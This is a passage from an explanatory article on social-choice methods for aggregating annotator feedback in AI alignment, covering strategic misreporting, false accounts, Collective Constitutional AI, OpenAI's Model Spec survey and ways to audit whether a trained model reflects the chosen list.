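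The loss from a random dictatorship has no limit in the worst case. Suppose 11 annotators value X at 0.01 and Y at nothing, and the 12th values Y at 1 and X at nothing. Y is much better in total, but the system picks it only one time in 12, so it achieves about 18% of the best total on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated the loss for people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers. In these four datasets, which contained no small minorities with such intense preferences, the loss was only a limited fraction of the best result. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, and the model left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have, as did ordinary reward training.

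### Paying annotators to be honest

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile while still taking into account how strongly people feel. The standard scheme, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose one annotator values X over Y by 5 units of money, and two others each value Y over X by 2. X wins by 5 to 4. Without the first annotator, Y would have won and the other two would have been better off by 4 in total, so the first annotator pays 4 and gains 1 overall. If the first annotator valued X over Y by only 3, claiming 5 would still make X win, but they would pay 4 for something worth 3 to them.

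Kleine Buening and colleagues review several proposals that adapt such payments to language models and object that payments are often impractical. Annotators normally expect to receive money for their work rather than pay for influence. The scheme also measures how much people care by what they would pay, which favours the rich. This may be tolerable when companies bid to appear in a chatbot's answers, but it would be a poor way to decide what an assistant tells people about assisted dying.

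A method by Hao and Duan, discussed in the same paper, rewards annotators with influence instead of money. Annotators give feedback in turn, and the system gives more weight to those who prove most accurate, so annotators who care about their future influence have a reason to be truthful. This suits questions of fact, where accuracy has a clear meaning. On a moral question, the system would have to treat some opinion as correct, and annotators could keep their influence by agreeing with it.

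### Keeping people in the dark

People find it harder to gain by lying if they don't know the voting rule or what others think. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on both kinds of ignorance, but warn that a developer often can't guarantee either, just as computer security engineers can't rely on attackers not knowing how a system works.

A developer who keeps secret the rule for turning votes into a list also can't expect the public to accept the list as fair, and outsiders can't check it. Free-riding also takes very little knowledge, since an annotator can guess, without seeing the other ballots, that F, the bland reply, will be popular.

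Drawing people and questions at random is a better way to keep annotators ignorant. An annotator who judges a few dozen pairs out of many thousands, without knowing which other pairs the developer will use, can hardly work out which false answer would help. The developer can publish the rule in full and still keep the draw secret until the voting is over. This works less well for a ballot of 15 principles that everybody reads in full.

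### One person with several accounts

A rule can be strategyproof and still reward people for voting more than once. If three annotators rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, and the one who gave the 3 opens two more accounts, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls from 6 to 3. In a large group, a second account nearly doubles a person's chance of being drawn in a random dictatorship. Conitzer and colleagues call the missing property false-name-proofness, and note that it matters for voting over the internet but not for a show of hands in a meeting.

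Small groups near the quota have the most to gain. On the original assisted-dying ballot, E's two supporters need only three false accounts to reach it. The accounts would raise the apparent number of annotators to 15 and the quota to five, which E would meet exactly. D's four honest supporters would no longer meet the quota, and PAV would replace one of the two overviews with E.

The most reliable defence against false accounts is to invite people instead of letting them sign up. If organisers draw names from a list of real people and send each a single invitation, nobody can join with a false account. An open website has to check identities, which costs money, deters people who value their privacy on a sensitive subject, and excludes those without documents. A developer might let anyone sign up to suggest candidates, since a good idea is useful whoever sends it, but restrict the vote to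 people it has invited.

### How much misreporting to expect

The theorems establish that profitable lies exist, but not how often an annotator could find one. A developer with complete ballots can measure this. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, define a participant's regret as the most they could gain by misreporting while everyone else's report stays the same:

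regretᵢ = max over false reports of uᵢ(result of the false report) − uᵢ(result of the honest report)

Engineers who train neural networks to run auctions include in the loss the most a bidder could gain by lying, so that the network learns to keep that gain small. An and Du warn that the search for the best lie can miss it, which makes the auction appear safer than it is. For a short approval ballot, a computer can avoid this problem by trying every false report.

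Under PAV, no single annotator can gain by misreporting on the original assisted-dying ballot, so regret is zero for all 12. If F is added, either D's four supporters (a third of the annotators) or the overviews' six (half), depending on the tie-break, could each gain an item by hiding their approval of F. One widely acceptable candidate can therefore matter more than the choice between two proportional rules. A developer could repeat this check on pilot ballots before settling on the candidates and the rule. The check assumes that the pilot ballots are honest, so it is best to collect them before anyone knows how they will be counted.

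Whether people take such opportunities probably depends on who they are. Someone who judges answers for pay and never uses the model has little reason to steer it, and careless judgments may be a bigger problem than deliberate misreporting. Members of a campaign group who volunteer for a public vote on a model's principles have a much stronger reason to steer it. How much influence each person has also matters. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average annotator supplied almost 1% of the comparisons.

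Ordinary preference data can't show whether annotators are misreporting their preferences, because the data record what people chose, not what they believed. An annotator who always prefers one kind of answer may be lying or may sincerely hold an unusual opinion, and a filter that removed the liars would also remove people with sincere minority views. A developer could learn more by telling a random half of the annotators exactly how their answers will affect the model. If the two halves then report noticeably different preferences, some of the difference is likely to be strategic.

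Lies about background can do as much harm, and they are easier to define because the facts are usually not in doubt. In the weighted sample of 12 described earlier, three annotators from a group with 40% of stakeholders counted as 1.6 people each, and the nine others as 0.8. If one of the nine falsely claims to belong to the group, all four apparent members count as 1.2, which raises the impostor's influence by half. The three real members then count as 3.6 people in total, which is short of the quota of four, so the group loses its place on the list.

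False claims of membership distort the feedback from small groups the most. Suppose 1% of 10,000 volunteers belong to a group that organisers want to hear from, and 2% of the others falsely claim membership to get a paid place. There are then 100 real members and 198 impostors, so about two thirds of the people claiming membership are impostors, even though 98% of outsiders told the truth. Organisers can reduce the temptation to lie by asking about background before they announce which groups they need, and by paying people the same whether or not they qualify. For a group this small, recruiting through an organisation that already knows the group's members would be safer.

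## Turning the list into model behaviour

A finished list affects a model's behaviour only after a developer puts it into the model. Developers can do this in several ways, and with any of them the model's behaviour can differ from the list.

### Training on the chosen answers

A developer can apply a voting rule to the ballots for each prompt and train the reward model on the resulting list instead of on each annotator's choices. The training labels then rank all listed answers equally and above every unlisted one.

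Suppose the developer has merged the three overviews on the assisted-dying ballot, and the list contains an overview and D, the answer that declines and points to sources. If the reward model learns the labels perfectly, both answers get the same score. Reinforcement learning then multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the old model gave an overview 90% of the time, declined 8% of the time and gave an opinion 2% of the time, strong training would make it give an overview 92% of the time and decline 8% of the time. D's supporters are a third of the annotators, but they would get the answer they accept in only about one reply in 12. With λ = 100, the strong setting used earlier, even a reward model that scored the overview just 0.02 too high would reduce D's share to about 1%.

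Supervised training gives the developer more control over these proportions. The developer uses the listed answers as examples, and the model learns to reproduce them. If two thirds of the examples are overviews and one third decline, a well-trained model will answer those prompts in roughly the same proportions. But the proportions also depend on the chatbot's temperature setting, which controls how random its answers are. If the first word determines which kind of answer follows, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 2/3 and 1/3 to 80% and 20%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives an overview.

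Both kinds of training also rely on the model to generalise. D's supporters accepted an answer that declines to discuss whether assisted dying is right. After training on it, the model might also decline questions about the law on assisted dying, or about hospice care. The ballot can't show whether the annotators would accept that, because it covered only one prompt.

### Several items in one reply

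Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the model list the winning answers as bullet points in a single reply. Every user would then see every item, however rare it was in the old model's answers.

Combining the items in one reply works only if they are compatible. An opinion with reasons can appear alongside an overview, but not alongside D, which declines to give an opinion. The developer could keep D's sources and drop the refusal, but some annotators may have approved D mainly for the refusal. Annotators who approved the items separately should therefore also judge the combined reply.

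A model that merges the items into one reply can also change them. It might shorten a minority's item to half a sentence or follow it with a rebuttal. To check for this, the developer can show the reply to people who approved each item and ask whether they still recognise their item in it.

### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI draws principles from the constitution during training, so a principle's influence depends partly on how often it is drawn. If 75 principles are drawn equally often, each accounts for 1.3% of the draws, and an idea that appears in six of them accounts for 8%. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution Anthropic was using in 2023. The paper mentions that a developer could instead draw principles with more support more often, but the researchers didn't try this.

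Principles can also conflict. Voting on each one separately can show that people want both friendly and objective answers, but not which they would choose when an objective answer would upset the user. In Anthropic's exercise, the model had to make these trade-offs itself.

A principle's wording affects how closely it controls a model's behaviour. Kyrychenko and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control. They also pointed out in 2025 that nobody had investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it.

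### A jury that votes on every answer

A developer can also hold a vote among simulated annotators each time the model answers. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a system with three stages:

1. From many people's comparisons, a training procedure learns a few shared reward functions, and a set of weights on them for each annotator. The weighted sum is that annotator's personal reward model.
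2. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several different answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As opinions change, the developer collects a small number of comparisons from new people and fits only their weights. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons per person can be enough.

In May 2026, Freedman tested the idea on invented annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. He replaced the learned reward functions with six moral values, including care, equality, authority and purity. Each century had two camps, such as traditionalists and reformists in the 16th. The personal reward models matched the annotators' true preferences between pairs of answers 86% to 91% of the time.

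Juries of 30 then voted on numbered answers to three questions. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and used four voting rules: Borda, Copeland, instant runoff and plurality (the answer with the most first-place votes wins). The table gives the most frequent winner, or two winners if the rules disagreed.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
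| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 |

On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury picked the 16th-century jury's answer under plurality and instant runoff, but the 20th-century jury's answer under Borda and Copeland. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another the most, so they probably gave most of their first places to the same answer. Borda and Copeland also count lower places, which helps an answer that jurors from all three centuries tolerate.

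Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from different populations. But disagreement among jurors alone doesn't explain the effect. The 20th-century jurors' rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.08, yet all four rules chose the same answer for them on every question.

The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, when the mixed jury voted by instant runoff, the most frequent winner won in only 41% of the draws. If the system drew a new jury for every reply, two users who asked the same question could easily get different answers.

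The experiment covers only three questions and invented people, so it shows that the rule can change the answer but not how often it would in practice. The design also limits the jury to picking one of the answers the model has written, so D's supporters might never see an answer they accept. New weights can't represent a value that the shared reward functions leave out.

Jurors' opinions go out of date too. Freedman suggests keeping only the jurors recruited in the last ω rounds. If the distribution of opinions in the population shifts by a distance of at most δ per round, out-of-date jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the current population. Keeping jurors from fewer rounds reduces this error but makes the jury smaller and therefore less representative.

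### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation in San Francisco, to collect votes from the public and use them to train a model. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't track race. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

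Voting began with 21 statements from the researchers, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement of their own. The researchers cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, such as a duty to report illegal activity. The average participant's 34 votes would cover about 12% of those 275.

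Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. For each statement s, the researchers then multiplied the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups:

score(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until these contained 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's existing constitution, so the votes did not determine the length of the list.

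In effect, this is a threshold rule that gives each opinion group a veto. Neither rate can be above 100%, so a statement needs at least 72.3% agreement in both groups. The published chart shows 708 people in group A and 386 in group B, slightly more in total than the 1,002 participants reported. With groups of those sizes, the rule could treat two statements like this:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Everyone combined | Kept? |
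|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 70% | 0.70 | 89% | No |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | 86% | Yes |

Ordinary approval voting would have ranked the first statement above the second.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. A bare majority isn't enough to pass a statement, but the veto protects only the groups the software identifies. If 100 members of group B reject a statement that everyone else accepts, agreement in group B is still 74% and the statement passes. The process also leaves out anything only one group wants.

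A proportional rule might still have kept many of the same statements. Group B makes up about 35% of the voters, and its members on average agree with at least 72% of the statements on the list, which is much more than a proportional share. A small group with unusual views could have a stronger complaint. Checking this would require estimating the many votes people didn't cast.

The votes showed little polarisation. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Some of this consensus may come from the statements being so general, and the researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

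Staff then edited and reworded the statements. Two people separately split them into distinct ideas, and three people separately merged duplicates. Each group settled its differences by discussion. About half the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

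The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The Elo scores below come from paid raters who compared the models' answers.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

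The difference in harmlessness is only just statistically significant. A lead of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was particularly large for disability.

The public model's answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the public model declining such questions more often. But it was more likely to answer controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

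These differences fit the public constitution's emphasis on impartiality, but the researchers didn't directly measure whether the model followed its principles. The model tended to agree with principles found only in the public constitution when it was shown them, but that doesn't mean it would act on them. Both models also trained on the same harmful prompts, so principles about other subjects may have had little influence. The raters came from a separate platform, so the results don't show whether the people who voted would have recognised their choices in the model's behaviour.

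### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It combines a small number of fixed rules with many defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people and compared their preferences with the Model Spec. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the US, and all could read English.

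Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, explained the ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. They didn't vote on the document itself. OpenAI had chosen prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and had a model write answers from different points of view.

A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

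An average agreement rate can hide a group that disagrees much more. If 90% of participants agreed with the rankings 84% of the time and the other 10% only 44% of the time, the average would still be 80%. The rankings also depend on how the model interprets the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected this interpretation, which may have made the agreement look closer than it was.

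OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

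If the automated method measured agreement by the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, it came close to the Kemeny rule from social choice theory. This rule chooses the ranking that matches as many of the annotators' pairwise preferences as possible. For the 23 annotators in the earlier example, it chooses B, C, A, which matches 39 of their 69 pairwise preferences, while the Borda count puts C first. The method could only choose among rankings that some wording of the Model Spec would produce, so even an exact version would have been more limited than the Kemeny rule.

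OpenAI's internal reviewers, not the participants, made the final decision, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company agreed to allow political content for a broad audience, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a proposal on erotica for adults. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) also lists the last two as popular proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt.

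OpenAI would probably have accepted both if it had counted only participants' preferences. Its reviewers weighed matters that the survey couldn't measure, such as the risk of mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. These are reasonable concerns, because someone who ranks answers to one prompt isn't judging what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But using them to decide meant that the survey was advisory and the company had a veto. OpenAI says changes to the highest-level rules are less likely to pass. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

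The survey also looked mainly for preferences that participants shared, so a change that a third wanted and the rest opposed was unlikely to become a proposal. A proportional rule applied to the proposals would therefore have come too late to help that third.

### What followed in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released a dataset from the survey, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full version keeps them all, even those that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four criteria for each prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings that are compatible with one another.

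Each short list therefore comes from score voting with a filter for conflicts. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria were to discuss polygyny's effects on women, and another was to keep to economics and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list included gender equality but left out the restriction to economics.

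A proportional rule might have kept different criteria, but the dataset isn't enough to work out which. Participants didn't see the criteria that others added, so each one was rated only by the person who added it, and nobody knows how many others would have approved it. For the full version, the researchers partly allow for this by multiplying a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated 10 by one person then scores 10, and one rated 6 on average by 16 people scores 12.

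The dataset's answers allow a clearer comparison between rules. Dong and colleagues used them in the veto study described earlier, where a majority threshold accepted some answers that a veto would have rejected.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company now changes the document. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Public feedback contributes to this process, but the article doesn't describe a public vote.

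The article also gives several reasons why OpenAI's models don't fully follow the document. The document describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months, so training may lag behind. Training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A developer who trains a model on a short list should expect the same problems.

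A public vote like the one in 2023 would be harder to use with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. People can approve a list one statement at a time, but the constitution explains values, and an explanation has to be coherent as a whole.

### Checking the finished model

To check whether groups still get answers they accept, the developer can sample the trained model's answers to new prompts, ask annotators to judge them, and measure how often each annotator gets an acceptable answer. In the example of reward training, the list covers D's supporters, but only 8% of the model's answers are acceptable to them. A sample of 20 answers would include none they accept about 18% of the time, so this test needs a fairly large sample for each prompt.

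A developer can also measure how much influence each annotator had on the list. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) gives a way to do this with imaginary budgets. Each listed behaviour costs one unit, which the annotators who approve it must pay between them. Annotators can have money left over, but the supporters of an unlisted behaviour can't have more than one unit left in total, or they could have bought it. Each annotator's budget is what they spend plus what they have left, and a larger budget means more influence.

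If annotators with the same ballot have the same budget, the possible budgets on the assisted-dying ballot are:

| List | Each supporter of the overviews | Each of D's supporters | Each of E's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | at least 1/2 | at most 1/4 | at most 1/2 |
| A, B, D | 1/3 to 1/2 | at least 1/4 | at most 1/2 |
| A, D, E | 1/6 to 1/3 | at least 1/4 | at least 1/2 |

If the list contains two overviews and D, everyone could have the same budget, such as 2/5, so the list is consistent with equal influence. If it contains three overviews, each of D's supporters has at most half the influence of someone who approves the overviews. If it contains A, D and E, each of E's supporters has at least one and a half times the influence of a supporter of the overviews. This imbalance may be acceptable if the goal is to cover as many people as possible, but the developer should report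 it.

Several sets of budgets usually fit the same list, so Boehmer and colleagues propose a method for choosing one. Everyone's budget grows steadily, and people spend it on listed candidates they approve as long as this doesn't break the limit on leftover money. In their experiments, lists with low minimum budgets tended to be less proportional by the EJR+ standard. The method works on any list, regardless of how it was chosen, so outsiders could use it if the developer published the ballots.

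Even a fair list needs a test of whether the model follows it on unseen prompts. OpenAI's tests for the Model Spec are a useful template. OpenAI tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It says that models helped write the prompts and short marking guides, and that at least one researcher reviewed every prompt. Another model then grades the answers using the guides. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, partly because it judged older models against rules that came later.

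A few examples per item can easily miss rare failures. If a model breaks a principle in 2% of relevant conversations, 50 prompts have a 36% chance of showing no failure at all, while 200 prompts have about a 2% chance. People should also grade some of the answers, because the grading model may misapply a principle in the same way as the model it is testing.

Bachmann and colleagues propose treating a deployed system as a voting rule, with people's preferences as its input and its behaviour as the outcome. A developer could then change the ballots and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. For example, adding a reworded copy of an overview shouldn't make the model decline less often. This test is quick if a jury votes on each answer. If the model was trained to follow the list, the developer would have to retrain it, perhaps using a smaller model to save money.

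Finally, the developer can repeat the exercise with other people. Hitzig and colleagues invited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Given two answers, both groups preferred the one that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This suggests that the criteria reflect more than the original participants' personal tastes, although they predict any one person's choice only modestly.

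The researchers also combined everyone's rankings by averaging each answer's position, which is equivalent to the Borda count. The criteria put about 75% of pairs in the same order as this collective ranking. A developer who reported only the 75% figure would overstate how well the criteria predict what individuals want.

Before recruiting anyone new, a developer can redraw the sample from the existing annotators many times and apply the voting rule to each draw, much as Freedman did with juries. If an item makes the list in only half the draws, its place probably depends on chance. Any new annotators should judge some of the old answers along with the model's current ones. If they approve the old answers and reject the current ones, the model has probably drifted from the list. If they reject both, either public opinion has changed or the first sample was unusual.
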